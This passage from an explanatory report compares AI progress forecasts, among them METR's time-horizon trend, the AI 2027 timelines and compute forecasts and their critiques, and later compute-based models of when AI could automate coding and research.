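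The size of Naam's gap is doubtful. METR did not measure the horizons he starts from, and converting them from ECI scores adds error. Some tasks that employees assign may also be impossible as written. If one in ten is, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which could greatly shorten its 80% horizon. A constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by about 18 months at the latest doubling time. Naam believes the gap keeps widening, which would matter much more, but four months of data from one company can't establish that.

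METR's November update directly tests judgment on tasks relevant to automating AI research. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true only if a design can clear METR's bar without being useful to its researchers. In another task, models were worse than humans at grading philosophical arguments.

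If the ratings are right, judgment is improving too, but nobody can yet say how fast, because a doubling time can't be calculated from a verbal scale. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. RL is also harder to apply to these tasks, so progress may continue to be fastest on the kind of work that METR's original suite measures best.

METR already uses evidence other than time horizons when it assesses new models. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this mainly on a limited-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a researcher. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain.

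## The AI 2027 timelines and compute forecasts

A month after METR introduced the time horizon, the AI Futures Project used it to forecast when AI would take over programming. The forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. Until the end of 2026, OpenBrain's AIs mainly get better at coding. In March 2027 they can do all of the company's programming, and by the end of that year they are superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

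The team did not generate the story from the models published with it. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, told Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that the team did much of the compute forecast early and copied it into the story. They made the timelines forecast later, mainly to explain their reasoning. The team made few changes to the story because moving its events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting.

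Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date was 2027 when the project began and 2028 by publication in April 2025, though he still thought 2027 was the most likely year. *Introducing AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten by co-author Scott Alexander, suggests treating the story as an 80th-percentile scenario for speed, which means there is about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that fast.

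### Extending the time horizon

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder". With 5% of its compute, the company must be able to run 30 of these AI agents for every human research engineer, each completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

The simpler method in the AI 2027 timelines forecast starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon, 15 minutes, and extends the trend to the horizon the forecasters think a superhuman coder needs. The table gives their medians, with 80% intervals in brackets.

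| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon required | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Same |
| Chance that doublings get faster | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that they stay constant | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that they get slower | 10% | 10% |
| Time added to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Same |
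| Time subtracted because labs have better models than the public | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Same |

Lifland thinks an AI that could reliably do six-month projects at a real company would be enough. He raised the requirement to ten years for METR's tasks because they are tidier than real work and METR doesn't time the best programmers.

These lengths are in working time, at 2,000 hours a year. Getting from 15 minutes to ten years takes 16.3 doublings, and getting to 1.5 months takes about ten. If each doubling takes a fraction *a* less time than the one before, and the first takes T months, then n doublings take

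time = T × (1 − (1 − a)^n) / a

The model sets *a* at 0.1 when growth accelerates. The table shows how this choice changes the date, counting from March 2025 and leaving out every other adjustment.

| Each doubling compared with the last | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% slower | March 2031 | 2039 |
| The same | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| 5% faster | March 2028 | June 2029 |
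| 10% faster | August 2027 | April 2028 |
| 15% faster | March 2027 | July 2027 |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, Lifland's date comes three years earlier. The required horizon also matters much less. Lifland's requirement is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, which adds more than two years if the doubling time is constant but only eight months if it shrinks by 10% with each doubling.

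Separately, the model accounts for AI speeding up research. A progress multiplier measures how many times faster algorithms improve than they would with human researchers alone. It starts at about 1.1 and, by the time the superhuman coder arrives, reaches 8.5 in Lifland's median estimate and 5.5 in Jurkovic's. The multiplier doesn't change compute growth, which accounts for half of progress at the 2024 pace, so a multiplier of 8.5 makes overall progress about 4.75 times as fast.

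### Adding up the gaps

Lifland gives more weight to a second method, which starts from RE-Bench, METR's test of research engineering. Lifland and Jurkovic count the test as saturated when an AI scores 1.5, roughly what they think the best human could achieve in eight hours on each task. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reaches that level in 2026. The forecasters then estimated, in months of progress at the 2024 pace, how much more AI would have to improve to do the real job.

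| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialised skills of AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

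FutureSearch's professional forecasters expected much more trouble with vague instructions and unforeseen problems. *Comments on AI 2027* similarly objects that people are bad at judging which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. The "anything else" row is meant to cover this, but nobody has evidence for its size.

The two methods gave these medians and 80% intervals for the superhuman coder:

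| Method | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | None |
| Benchmark and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The last row includes the forecasters' adjustments for factors the models omit. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch says it added about a year, mainly because governments might intervene, labs might stumble, or labs might not make coding their first priority.

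Compute plays only a small role in either method. Lifland and Jurkovic halve its growth from 2029, when they expect spending to become harder to increase. They suggest that doublings may have been faster since 2024 because of more training on agentic tasks. If that training was part of the catch-up in RL compute, doublings could slow again when the catch-up ends, but they give a slowdown only a 10% chance in their model.

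### Where the compute goes

AI 2027 addresses the shift away from pretraining in its *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). The forecast projects that the world's AI chips will grow from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. Each year, chips would become 1.35 times as efficient and factories would produce 1.65 times as much chip area. The leading company's share would rise from about 5% to between 15% and 20%, so its own compute would grow 3.4-fold a year.

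Dean modelled that company on OpenAI and divided its compute by use. The last two columns each cover a single quarter.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | First quarter of 2027 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average H100 equivalents | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |
| Total FLOP | 2.5×10^27 | 10^28 | 4×10^28 | 2×10^28 | 4×10^28 |
| Pretraining | 24% | 20% | 16% | 3% | 1% |
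| RL and other post-training | 16% | 20% | 24% | 27% | 19% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI workers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring AIs | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

AI 2027 forecasts that pretraining compute will grow about tenfold between 2024 and 2026, to 6×10^27 FLOP, then fall by more than two-thirds in 2027 because OpenBrain keeps improving the large model it has just trained. Post-training compute grows about 60-fold between 2024 and 2027. OpenBrain also uses inference to produce synthetic training data. Models generate many attempts at a problem, a grader selects the good ones, and the company trains on them.

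Dean lists each use of compute separately, so the forecast doesn't need an exchange rate between them. But it has no formula for how capable a model becomes with a given mix of pretraining and RL. The capabilities come from the scenario, and the division of compute depends on them. For example, experiments take 35% of compute in late 2027 because by then AIs in the scenario do the research and need compute to test their ideas. Dean considers the totals an informed forecast but calls the division a "best guess".

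### From AI workers to research speed

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI assistance makes algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year. The multiplier then rises very quickly. The last column below converts each multiplier into the time human researchers would need to make the same progress.

| Quarter of 2027 | AI workers | Tokens per second, each | Progress multiplier | Human research time |
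|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | 230 | 4 | 1 year |
| Second | 400,000 | 290 | 10 | 2.5 years |
| Third | 500,000 | 360 | 50 | 12.5 years |
| Fourth | 600,000 | 430 | 2,000 | 500 years |

OpenBrain uses only 6% of its compute to run these workers. Dean reasons that a larger share would produce more research ideas than the company could test.

Over the year, the number of workers doubles, their speed nearly doubles and compute for experiments grows fivefold, but the multiplier grows 500-fold. Almost all of the increase must come from better researchers learning more from each experiment. Dean doesn't calculate the multiplier from the compute, so a reader can accept every compute figure and still reject the acceleration.

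The later multipliers also imply large gains in efficiency. If human researchers make algorithms three times as efficient each year, 12.5 years of their work would make algorithms almost a million times as efficient. GATE's default settings cap the total gain at 10,000-fold.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a physicist who writes online as titotal published a detailed critique of the timelines forecast, aimed mainly at the time-horizon method. The central objection was that Lifland and Jurkovic had given the accelerating curve 40% to 45% of the probability with little justification, and that many other curves fit the past data but give very different forecasts.

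Titotal also showed that the curve reaches an infinite time horizon on the same date whatever the starting horizon. As n grows, the formula above approaches T/a, which is 45 months with the model's values, or December 2028. An AI that began with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that began with 15 minutes. The date depends heavily on *a*, for which there was hardly any evidence. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite in 2032, and if each takes 15% less, it does so in 2027.

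AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from December 2025, concedes that the original argument for acceleration was underdeveloped. But by then Lifland thought the accelerating curve deserved more than 45% probability, for two reasons. An AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so if such an AI is possible, the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. And long projects rely on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that can do a one-year project may need to learn little more to do a two-year one.

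These arguments make it reasonable to expect acceleration at some point, but they don't establish that it begins at a 15-minute horizon. Lifland's intuition was that acceleration would become substantial only for projects of weeks to months. The reply to the objection about the starting point is that anyone who assumes a much shorter horizon should also assume a longer doubling time, because doublings in the model get easier as the AI becomes more capable. This makes the curve coherent, but the date still depends on a guess about *a*.

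METR's later measurements haven't settled the dispute. Without AIs speeding up research, the accelerating curve predicts 5.6 doublings between March 2025 and November 2026, an average of one every 3.6 months. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is also about 3.6 months, but a constant rate would fit that figure equally well. If the doubling time stayed at 3.6 months, the horizon would reach Jurkovic's requirement in March 2028 and Lifland's in early 2030.

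Titotal's test against past data exposed a programming error. Running the model backwards gave progress multipliers below 1 for earlier years, which would mean AI had slowed research down. The code was supposed to interpolate the multiplier minus 1, which would give 1.87 halfway from 1.1 to 8.5, but it interpolated the multiplier itself and gave 3.06. Fixing the error moved the median nine months later. The accelerating curve then matched past time horizons much better, which AI Futures Project attributes partly to luck because nobody had run the test before publication.

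The authors also apologised for a widely shared graph of the time horizon. Its curve did not come from the model, and a separate error made the curve rise too steeply in 2025. They had cited new AI releases that were close to the curve as evidence for their forecast.

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, mostly after suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, added 13 months to the time-horizon model's median. Together, the corrections moved that median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters consider this normal for a new field. But the median moved by more than two years after outside review, so the original forecast should have had wider intervals. Lifland's all-things-considered date of 2030 has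 held up better than either model's original output.

### The pace of events

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) grades the scenario by its pace, where 100% means that events happen on schedule and 50% means that they take twice as long. It puts the overall pace at about 65%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software repairs, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. The time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical model run that matched the scenario's dates, but at only 66% of the pace in the faulty graph.

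By August 2026 the estimate had risen to 70–90% of the story's pace (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The story's superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication, so at that pace it would arrive between mid-2027 and January 2028. Superintelligence would follow between spring 2028 and early 2029.

The increase from 65% doesn't show that progress sped up by that much, because the set of predictions also changed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* drops the mid-2025 benchmarks and the late-2025 compute figures. It describes the story's account of coding automation in early 2026 as very accurate, and its account of the middle of the year as more of a miss. In the story, China's government merges the country's AI projects, which does not appear to have happened.

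A steady pace is also a doubtful guide to 2027, because the scenario's multiplier stays below 2 in the months graded so far. Those months provide little evidence about the explosive growth that follows. In February the authors calculated that progress at 65% of the scenario's pace would put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in compute and research staff, the range became mid-2028 to mid-2030.

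### The compute projections against the record

Dean's totals have been close, though mostly a little low. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Epoch AI has also estimated OpenAI's capacity and spending.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in world AI compute, 2025 | 2.1-fold | 3-fold |
| OpenAI's H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | About 1.6 million | 1.7 million |
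| Leading company's compute spending, 2026 | $30 billion to $40 billion | About $50 billion committed by OpenAI |
| Share of compute serving customers, 2025 | 30% | About half at OpenAI |
| Largest training run by February 2026 | 4×10^27 FLOP | 5×10^26 FLOP, the largest known |

The second forecast applies Dean's growth rate to his figure of 460,000 for the end of 2024. Dean also expected the leading company to use about 10 gigawatts by December 2027, and OpenAI planned internally for a capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts that year.

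The forecast's clearest miss is the size of the largest training run. Dean foresaw that RL would catch up with pretraining but still expected the models finished in early 2026 and early 2027 each to use four or five times as much total training compute as the one before. In February 2026, AI Futures Project thought no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, though it could not be sure because companies disclose so little.

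Dean also expected the share of compute serving customers to fall, but at OpenAI it rose. The immediate effect on research is small. Dean allocated 68% of the company's 2025 compute to training, synthetic data, experiments and AI workers. If the true figure was about 50%, compute growth at his forecast rate would make up the difference in three months.

The estimate for experiments matters more because, in the story, OpenBrain speeds up research in 2027 partly by raising the share of compute for experiments from 6% to 35%. A company that already devotes much of its compute to experiments has less room for such an increase. Dean assumed that OpenAI used 40% of its 2024 compute for training runs and 4% for experiments. Epoch AI's spending estimates put the final runs for released models at only about 7%, far less than experiments and other development work. The categories don't match exactly,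 since Dean's training runs may include models that OpenAI never released.

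## A model that ties the time horizon back to compute growth

In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues modeled how the time-horizon trend would change if compute grew more slowly. They concluded that the horizon's growth rate would fall in proportion to that of compute, so it would halve if compute growth halved. In their main scenario, the slowdown delays a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033.

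### From compute to the horizon

The model has four quantities that change over time:

- Y is METR's 50% time horizon, in minutes.
- C is training compute, in FLOP.
- E is experimental compute, the FLOP a developer spends on research runs.
- A is the algorithmic multiplier, so A × C is effective training compute.

The first equation is Y = F(A × C), where F is some unknown function. The second describes how algorithms improve:

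dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here dA/dt is the rate at which the multiplier rises, and k is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas are to find as algorithms improve. (This β is unrelated to the slope of METR's success curve.) Economists use the same equation for research in general, usually with researchers as the input, but Whitfill and colleagues used compute instead.

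Let g stand for a growth rate, so that g_E is the growth rate of experimental compute. Dividing the second equation by A gives

g_A = k × E^λ / A^β

If E grows steadily, g_A settles at the rate where the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast. That happens when λ × g_E = β × g_A, or

g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

At current growth rates, any departure from this steady state halves within months, so the model ignores it.

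The first equation implies that the horizon grows at the rate

g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A) = γ × (g_C + (λ/β) × g_E)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If training and experiments keep constant shares of total research compute, R = C + E, both grow at the rate g_R and the formula becomes

g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g_R

γ could change as models improve, but g_Y and g_R were both roughly constant between 2019 and 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant too, even though effective compute rose enormously. A constant γ means that F is a power law. If F remains a power law, the horizon's growth rate will stay the same multiple of compute's growth rate.

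### Reconstructing OpenAI's compute

Whitfill and colleagues estimated that multiple from data on OpenAI, the company with the most available for both quantities. They took its research spending, excluding inference, for 2018 to 2025 from its nonprofit tax returns and Epoch AI's estimates. For 2022 they assumed OpenAI spent nothing on inference, although it was already selling access to GPT-3. To convert dollars into FLOP, they had to guess which chips the company used, what it paid for them and how fully it used them.

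On a logarithmic scale, the resulting compute series is roughly a straight line with nearly the same slope as the time horizon's, so the multiple is close to 1.

For the years to 2030, the model uses OpenAI's spending projections, as reported by The Information, and assumes that FLOP per dollar will keep improving at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute follows its old trend until about 2028 and grows more slowly afterwards.

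There are good reasons to expect some slowdown. Becker (2025), one of the model's three authors, considers money a more likely limit than power in his talk *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*. Epoch AI points to waits that lengthen as projects grow. A lab can buy up to $1 billion of chips in about half a year, but a very large data center with its own power plant takes two to three years, and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five.

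### The delays, with one worked by hand

A simplified calculation comes close to the published result for a one-month horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of METR's original study, extrapolates from o1's horizon of 39 minutes with a doubling time of 218 days. A one-month horizon is eight doublings away, so the trend reaches it in autumn 2029, counting from the end of 2024.

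Now suppose that compute growth falls to a third of its old rate at the start of 2028. By then the horizon has doubled five times, to about 21 hours, and needs three more doublings. Each takes 654 days instead of 218:

delay = 3 × (654 − 218) days = 3.6 years

The horizon reaches a month in spring 2033. The same method gives the other delays in the table.

| Milestone | Doublings left at the start of 2028 | Delay by this method | Published delay |
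|---|---|---|---|
| One week at 50% | 0.9 | 1.1 years | 2 years |
| One month at 50% | 3.0 | 3.6 years | About 4 years |
| One month at 80% | 5.3 | 6.3 years | 7 years |

The published delays are all a little longer, as they would be if the slowdown began some months earlier. The 80% milestone is delayed most because 80% horizons are about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, so reaching it takes another 2.3 doublings, all of which fall in the slow period.

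### Evidence that the horizon follows a power law

If F is a power law, plotting log horizon against log training compute should give a straight line for each family of models that share algorithms, and the slope should be the same for every family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families whose members differ mainly in size. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's directly, though less carefully than METR usually does.

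A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model divided its compute between size and data. The slope, γ, is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

The largest models fall slightly below the line. A curve that allows for this fits a little better, at 97%, but it lengthens the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven. On the curve, each further increase in compute adds less to the horizon, so reaching any milestone takes more compute, and more of that growth has to come after the slowdown. Data from two model families isn't enough to tell whether the line or the curve is right, so the delays are much less certain than the good fit suggests.

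### Whether algorithmic progress needs compute

The second equation is more uncertain. It assumes that algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute allows, which Becker described in a talk as a "very contestable but standard assumption from economics".

Becker defended it on the podcast Latent Space in 2026, arguing that researchers have to run many experiments to learn which ideas work, and that the advantages of some, such as the transformer, show up much better at large scale. If experiments were unnecessary, a lab could ask its researchers for their best ideas and put them straight into its next model. He accepts that some innovations took little compute to find.

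The two straight lines can't establish that compute growth caused the time horizon to grow, because many things at OpenAI, including its staff, grew exponentially over the same years. A chart of staff against the horizon would also look proportional. One can estimate the size of compute's effect from the lines only by assuming that compute is the cause.

If algorithms instead keep improving at their old pace regardless of compute growth, only g_C slows. Whitfill and colleagues take an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. With that value, halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by about a quarter instead of half. In the worked example, the delay to a one-month horizon would shrink from 3.6 years to about 11 months. METR's original researchers expected an outcome between these two cases, with more investment in algorithms partly making up for limits on compute.

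Adding human researchers to the model doesn't change the result much. Whitfill and colleagues find that halving compute growth still slows the horizon's growth by about 45% when labor has a weight of two-thirds and compute one-third. OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year, so people contributed little to the growth in research inputs.

AI workers might contribute much more. If they multiplied the effective research workforce tenfold a year, the same formula would give faster horizon growth than before, even if compute growth were cut in half. The main version of the model has no labor term, so it excludes this possibility and, with it, a software-only singularity. The paper states this limitation and restricts the forecast to the period before any such singularity begins.

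In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson disputes the assumption and argues there is a good chance that a shortage of compute would not stop AIs from improving algorithms faster and faster. Becker expects this acceleration later than many of his colleagues do because AI would have to do all the jobs in AI research, including a long tail that no benchmark covers, such as replacing failed chips.

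The data don't show which of the two views is right. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses figures from four labs for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well labor can substitute for research compute. A later paper that Whitfill and Wu both co-wrote describes the findings as inconclusive.

That paper, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, replaces the assumption with a condition that researchers can test. Progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs if

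return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Each effect is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The return to research corresponds to λ/β in the earlier model, which assumes the second factor is zero. With existing data, the condition holds only if each extra ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive. The paper's rough estimate since the arrival of coding agents is 9%, though that figure has been rising. In a note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and cite the slowdown model as a reason progress might slow instead.

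At Becker's talk, a listener objected that the forecast also ignores unforeseen technical advances. Becker replied that all predictions do, and that extending straight lines on logarithmic charts has predicted AI progress well over many orders of magnitude. He expects these trends to continue unless the inputs change, but agreed that another advance like the transformer could break the trend.

### What total compute leaves out

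The model counts every FLOP the same, whether it is spent on RL, pretraining or a failed experiment. Forecasters therefore don't need to know how large GPT-5's training run was or how much of it was RL, and they can still use the same compute series after the shift away from pretraining.

But the final formula also assumes that training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate. At OpenAI, total compute capacity grew about fourfold a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while the compute used for flagship training runs barely grew. With training compute growth (g_C) at zero and λ/β at 0.95, the time horizon should have grown about half as fast as the formula based on total compute predicts, but it grew faster than before.

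In the model, only algorithmic progress, the multiplier A, is left to explain the high early returns to RL. A must also account for the gains from longer reasoning, because F has no term for inference compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that A grows 3.5-fold a year, but their 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold. An estimate this uncertain is consistent with almost any outcome, so a forecaster can't use it to predict whether the next tenfold increase in RL compute will help as much as the last.

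The data also come from a single company. When the hosts of Latent Space pointed out that a failing lab's chips would go to its rivals, Becker replied that the argument applies equally to the whole industry, or to dollars instead of FLOP. He called his picture "extremely simple" and agreed that such changes could matter a lot.

### The 2026 data

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the horizon now grows about tenfold a year, but compute growth has not sped up to match. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. In logarithmic terms, the horizon's growth rate is 1.9 times that of the chip stock and 1.7 times that of OpenAI's compute, which grows fourfold a year. The model requires this ratio to stay constant, but it was close to 1 in OpenAI's data up to 2025.

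The catch-up in RL compute could have raised the multiple temporarily. Becker had expected the seven-month doubling time to hold, and he told Latent Space that Claude Opus 4.5 had partly falsified his trend line. He added that departures from the trend may also reflect how hard METR's tasks happen to be at a given length.

Two other explanations still treat compute as central. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos may owe its abilities to an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic can't sustain. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress in 2026 came from fixing its pretraining problems, applying two years of research at once and using compute it had already accumulated. If so, compute can take years to affect released models, and the multiple will look too low while a company is accumulating chips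 and too high when it uses them.

None of this tests the central prediction, because compute growth hasn't yet slowed. But the faster doubling implies shorter delays than those published. If it continues, AIs will reach a one-month horizon in mid-2027 at 50% reliability and in early 2028 at 80%, before a slowdown in 2028 could delay either by much. If compute growth fell to a third, a one-year horizon would arrive in mid-2029 instead of mid-2028.

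Even if the doubling time returned to seven months at the start of 2027, the 50% horizon would reach the one-month mark before 2028. The 80% horizon would still be late, but by a little over two years instead of seven.

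## The AI Futures Model and its revisions through November 2026

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 forecast with a more detailed model, the AI Futures Model. Like the slowdown model of Whitfill and colleagues, it links METR's time horizon to effective compute, so slower compute growth delays the forecast date. It also accounts for AIs taking over research work and speeding up their own improvement, which the slowdown model leaves out. The Project has revised its forecasts several times since, most sharply in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to.

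### From coding to research taste

The model's first stage ends when an Automated Coder (AC) arrives. An AC working without human programmers would be as productive as a leading lab's human programmers working without AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* lets the lab use 5% of its compute to run the AC.

Predicting when the AC will arrive requires an estimate of how much effective compute it would take. Cotra, Davidson and GATE based their estimates on the human brain. The AI Futures Project instead estimates how the time horizon has grown with effective compute, chooses the horizon it thinks an AC would need, and extends the trend to that horizon.

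If the horizon has doubled every seven months while effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, each doubling took about a fourfold increase in effective compute. If an AC needs ten more doublings and each takes another fourfold increase, it would require 4^10, or about a million, times the current effective compute. If each doubling instead takes 10% less growth than the one before, measured on a logarithmic scale, an AC would require only about 8,000 times the current effective compute. At 10.7-fold growth a year, a lab would reach the lower requirement in 3.8 years and the higher one in 5.8.

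In the full model, growth in effective compute slows as money, chips, power and recruits run short, and speeds up as AIs do more of the coding.

The second stage covers research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Automated coding lets a lab set up experiments faster, and better taste makes each experiment more valuable. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers unnecessary. How long the stage takes depends on how good the AIs' taste is when the AC arrives, how fast it improves, and how short the lab is of compute for experiments.

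In the third stage, AIs with better taste improve algorithms, which produces AIs with better taste still. The Project calls it a taste-only singularity if this loop accelerates with no extra compute or coding. That happens if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With median parameters, taste improves too slowly, and each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. But doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% each takes less than 0.7 times as long as the one before.

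If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take 45 months in the median case and 17 months at a ratio of 0.7. Growing compute shortens both times, so a slow loop can still lead to superintelligence within a few years. In Lifland's simulations, the chance of getting from an AC to superintelligence was 26% in under one year and 43% in under three.

The model has no separate input for RL. Gains from RL can appear only as better software or a steeper time-horizon trend, so the forecasters have to judge how long those gains will last.

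### The first forecasts and their sensitivity

With Lifland's parameters, the model gave a median AC date of late 2030. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Kokotajlo's parameters gave 2029, and he added a year for caution.

These dates were much later than those from the Project's AI 2027 model. With median inputs and accelerating horizon growth, the older model put the arrival of the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one put it in December 2031.

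| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Updated parameters, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Counting compute for experiments as an input to research | 1 year |

About two of the five years therefore came from modeling compute more carefully. Another part came from correcting how the older model handled diminishing returns. That model assumed that an AI that doubled research effort would double the rate of progress forever.

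The forecast was still very sensitive to the shape of the time-horizon trend. When Kokotajlo made horizon growth purely exponential and kept his other parameters, the model predicted the AC in 2034, five years later than before. With exponential growth at the faster pace measured since 2024, a doubling about every four months, it predicted 2030.

Kokotajlo thought the faster pace probably came from the catch-up in RL compute and would fall back towards the long-run average once the catch-up ended. METR's latest measurements show no such slowdown, but he had allowed a year or two for it to appear.

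### Kwa's smaller model

Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original time-horizon study, thought the AI Futures Model relied too heavily on the time horizon. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), he pointed out that changing one parameter, which sets how quickly horizon doublings get easier, could move the model's AC date from 2028 to 2049. His own model leaves out the time horizon and has 8 parameters instead of 33.

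The model describes the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, f, as an S-shaped function of effective compute:

f = 1 / (1 + (E_half / E)^v)

E is the effective compute of the best AI, and E_half is the level at which AI can do half the tasks. The exponent v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute. Software efficiency S grows at the rate

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

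Here L is human labor and C is compute. As in Davidson's model, people concentrate on the tasks that remain, so their labor counts 1/(1 − f) times as much. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labor and compute, and β sets how much harder software becomes to improve.

With values from the middle of Kwa's ranges, AI could do 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026 and v is about 0.35. Reaching 99% then takes about two million times as much effective compute. Kwa assumes software was improving fivefold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold a year, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If that rate held, AI would reach 99% in autumn 2031. In the simulations, automation speeds up research, but compute growth slows from 2029 and ideas get harder to find. The median date in the simulations is 2032.

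Compute does more than labor to raise research output in this model. At 99% automation, each person's work counts for 100 times as much, but with α, the weight on labor, at 0.2 (near the middle of Kwa's range), research output rises only 2.5-fold. Changing α therefore barely affects the date, while slower automation or a higher β can delay it by years. Even a β of 0.9 moves the median only to 2034.

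Kwa assumed that AI never automates every task, that plentiful work on one task cannot make up for scarce work on another, and that research taste gets no separate boost. These assumptions favour later dates. He still concluded that any reasonable model predicts superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. He noted that developers had found gains in pretraining, then RL, then inference, and that one or two more such sources could keep progress going.

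If a forecast date changes little under these simplifications, it is less likely to result from one odd parameter. However, the parameters are educated guesses, and nobody can properly check the model against the past because AI automated very little research before 2025.

### Coding uplift and revenue as new anchors

By August 2026 the Project's forecasts for the AC had moved much earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives these medians, with 80% intervals in brackets:

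| Forecaster | December 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
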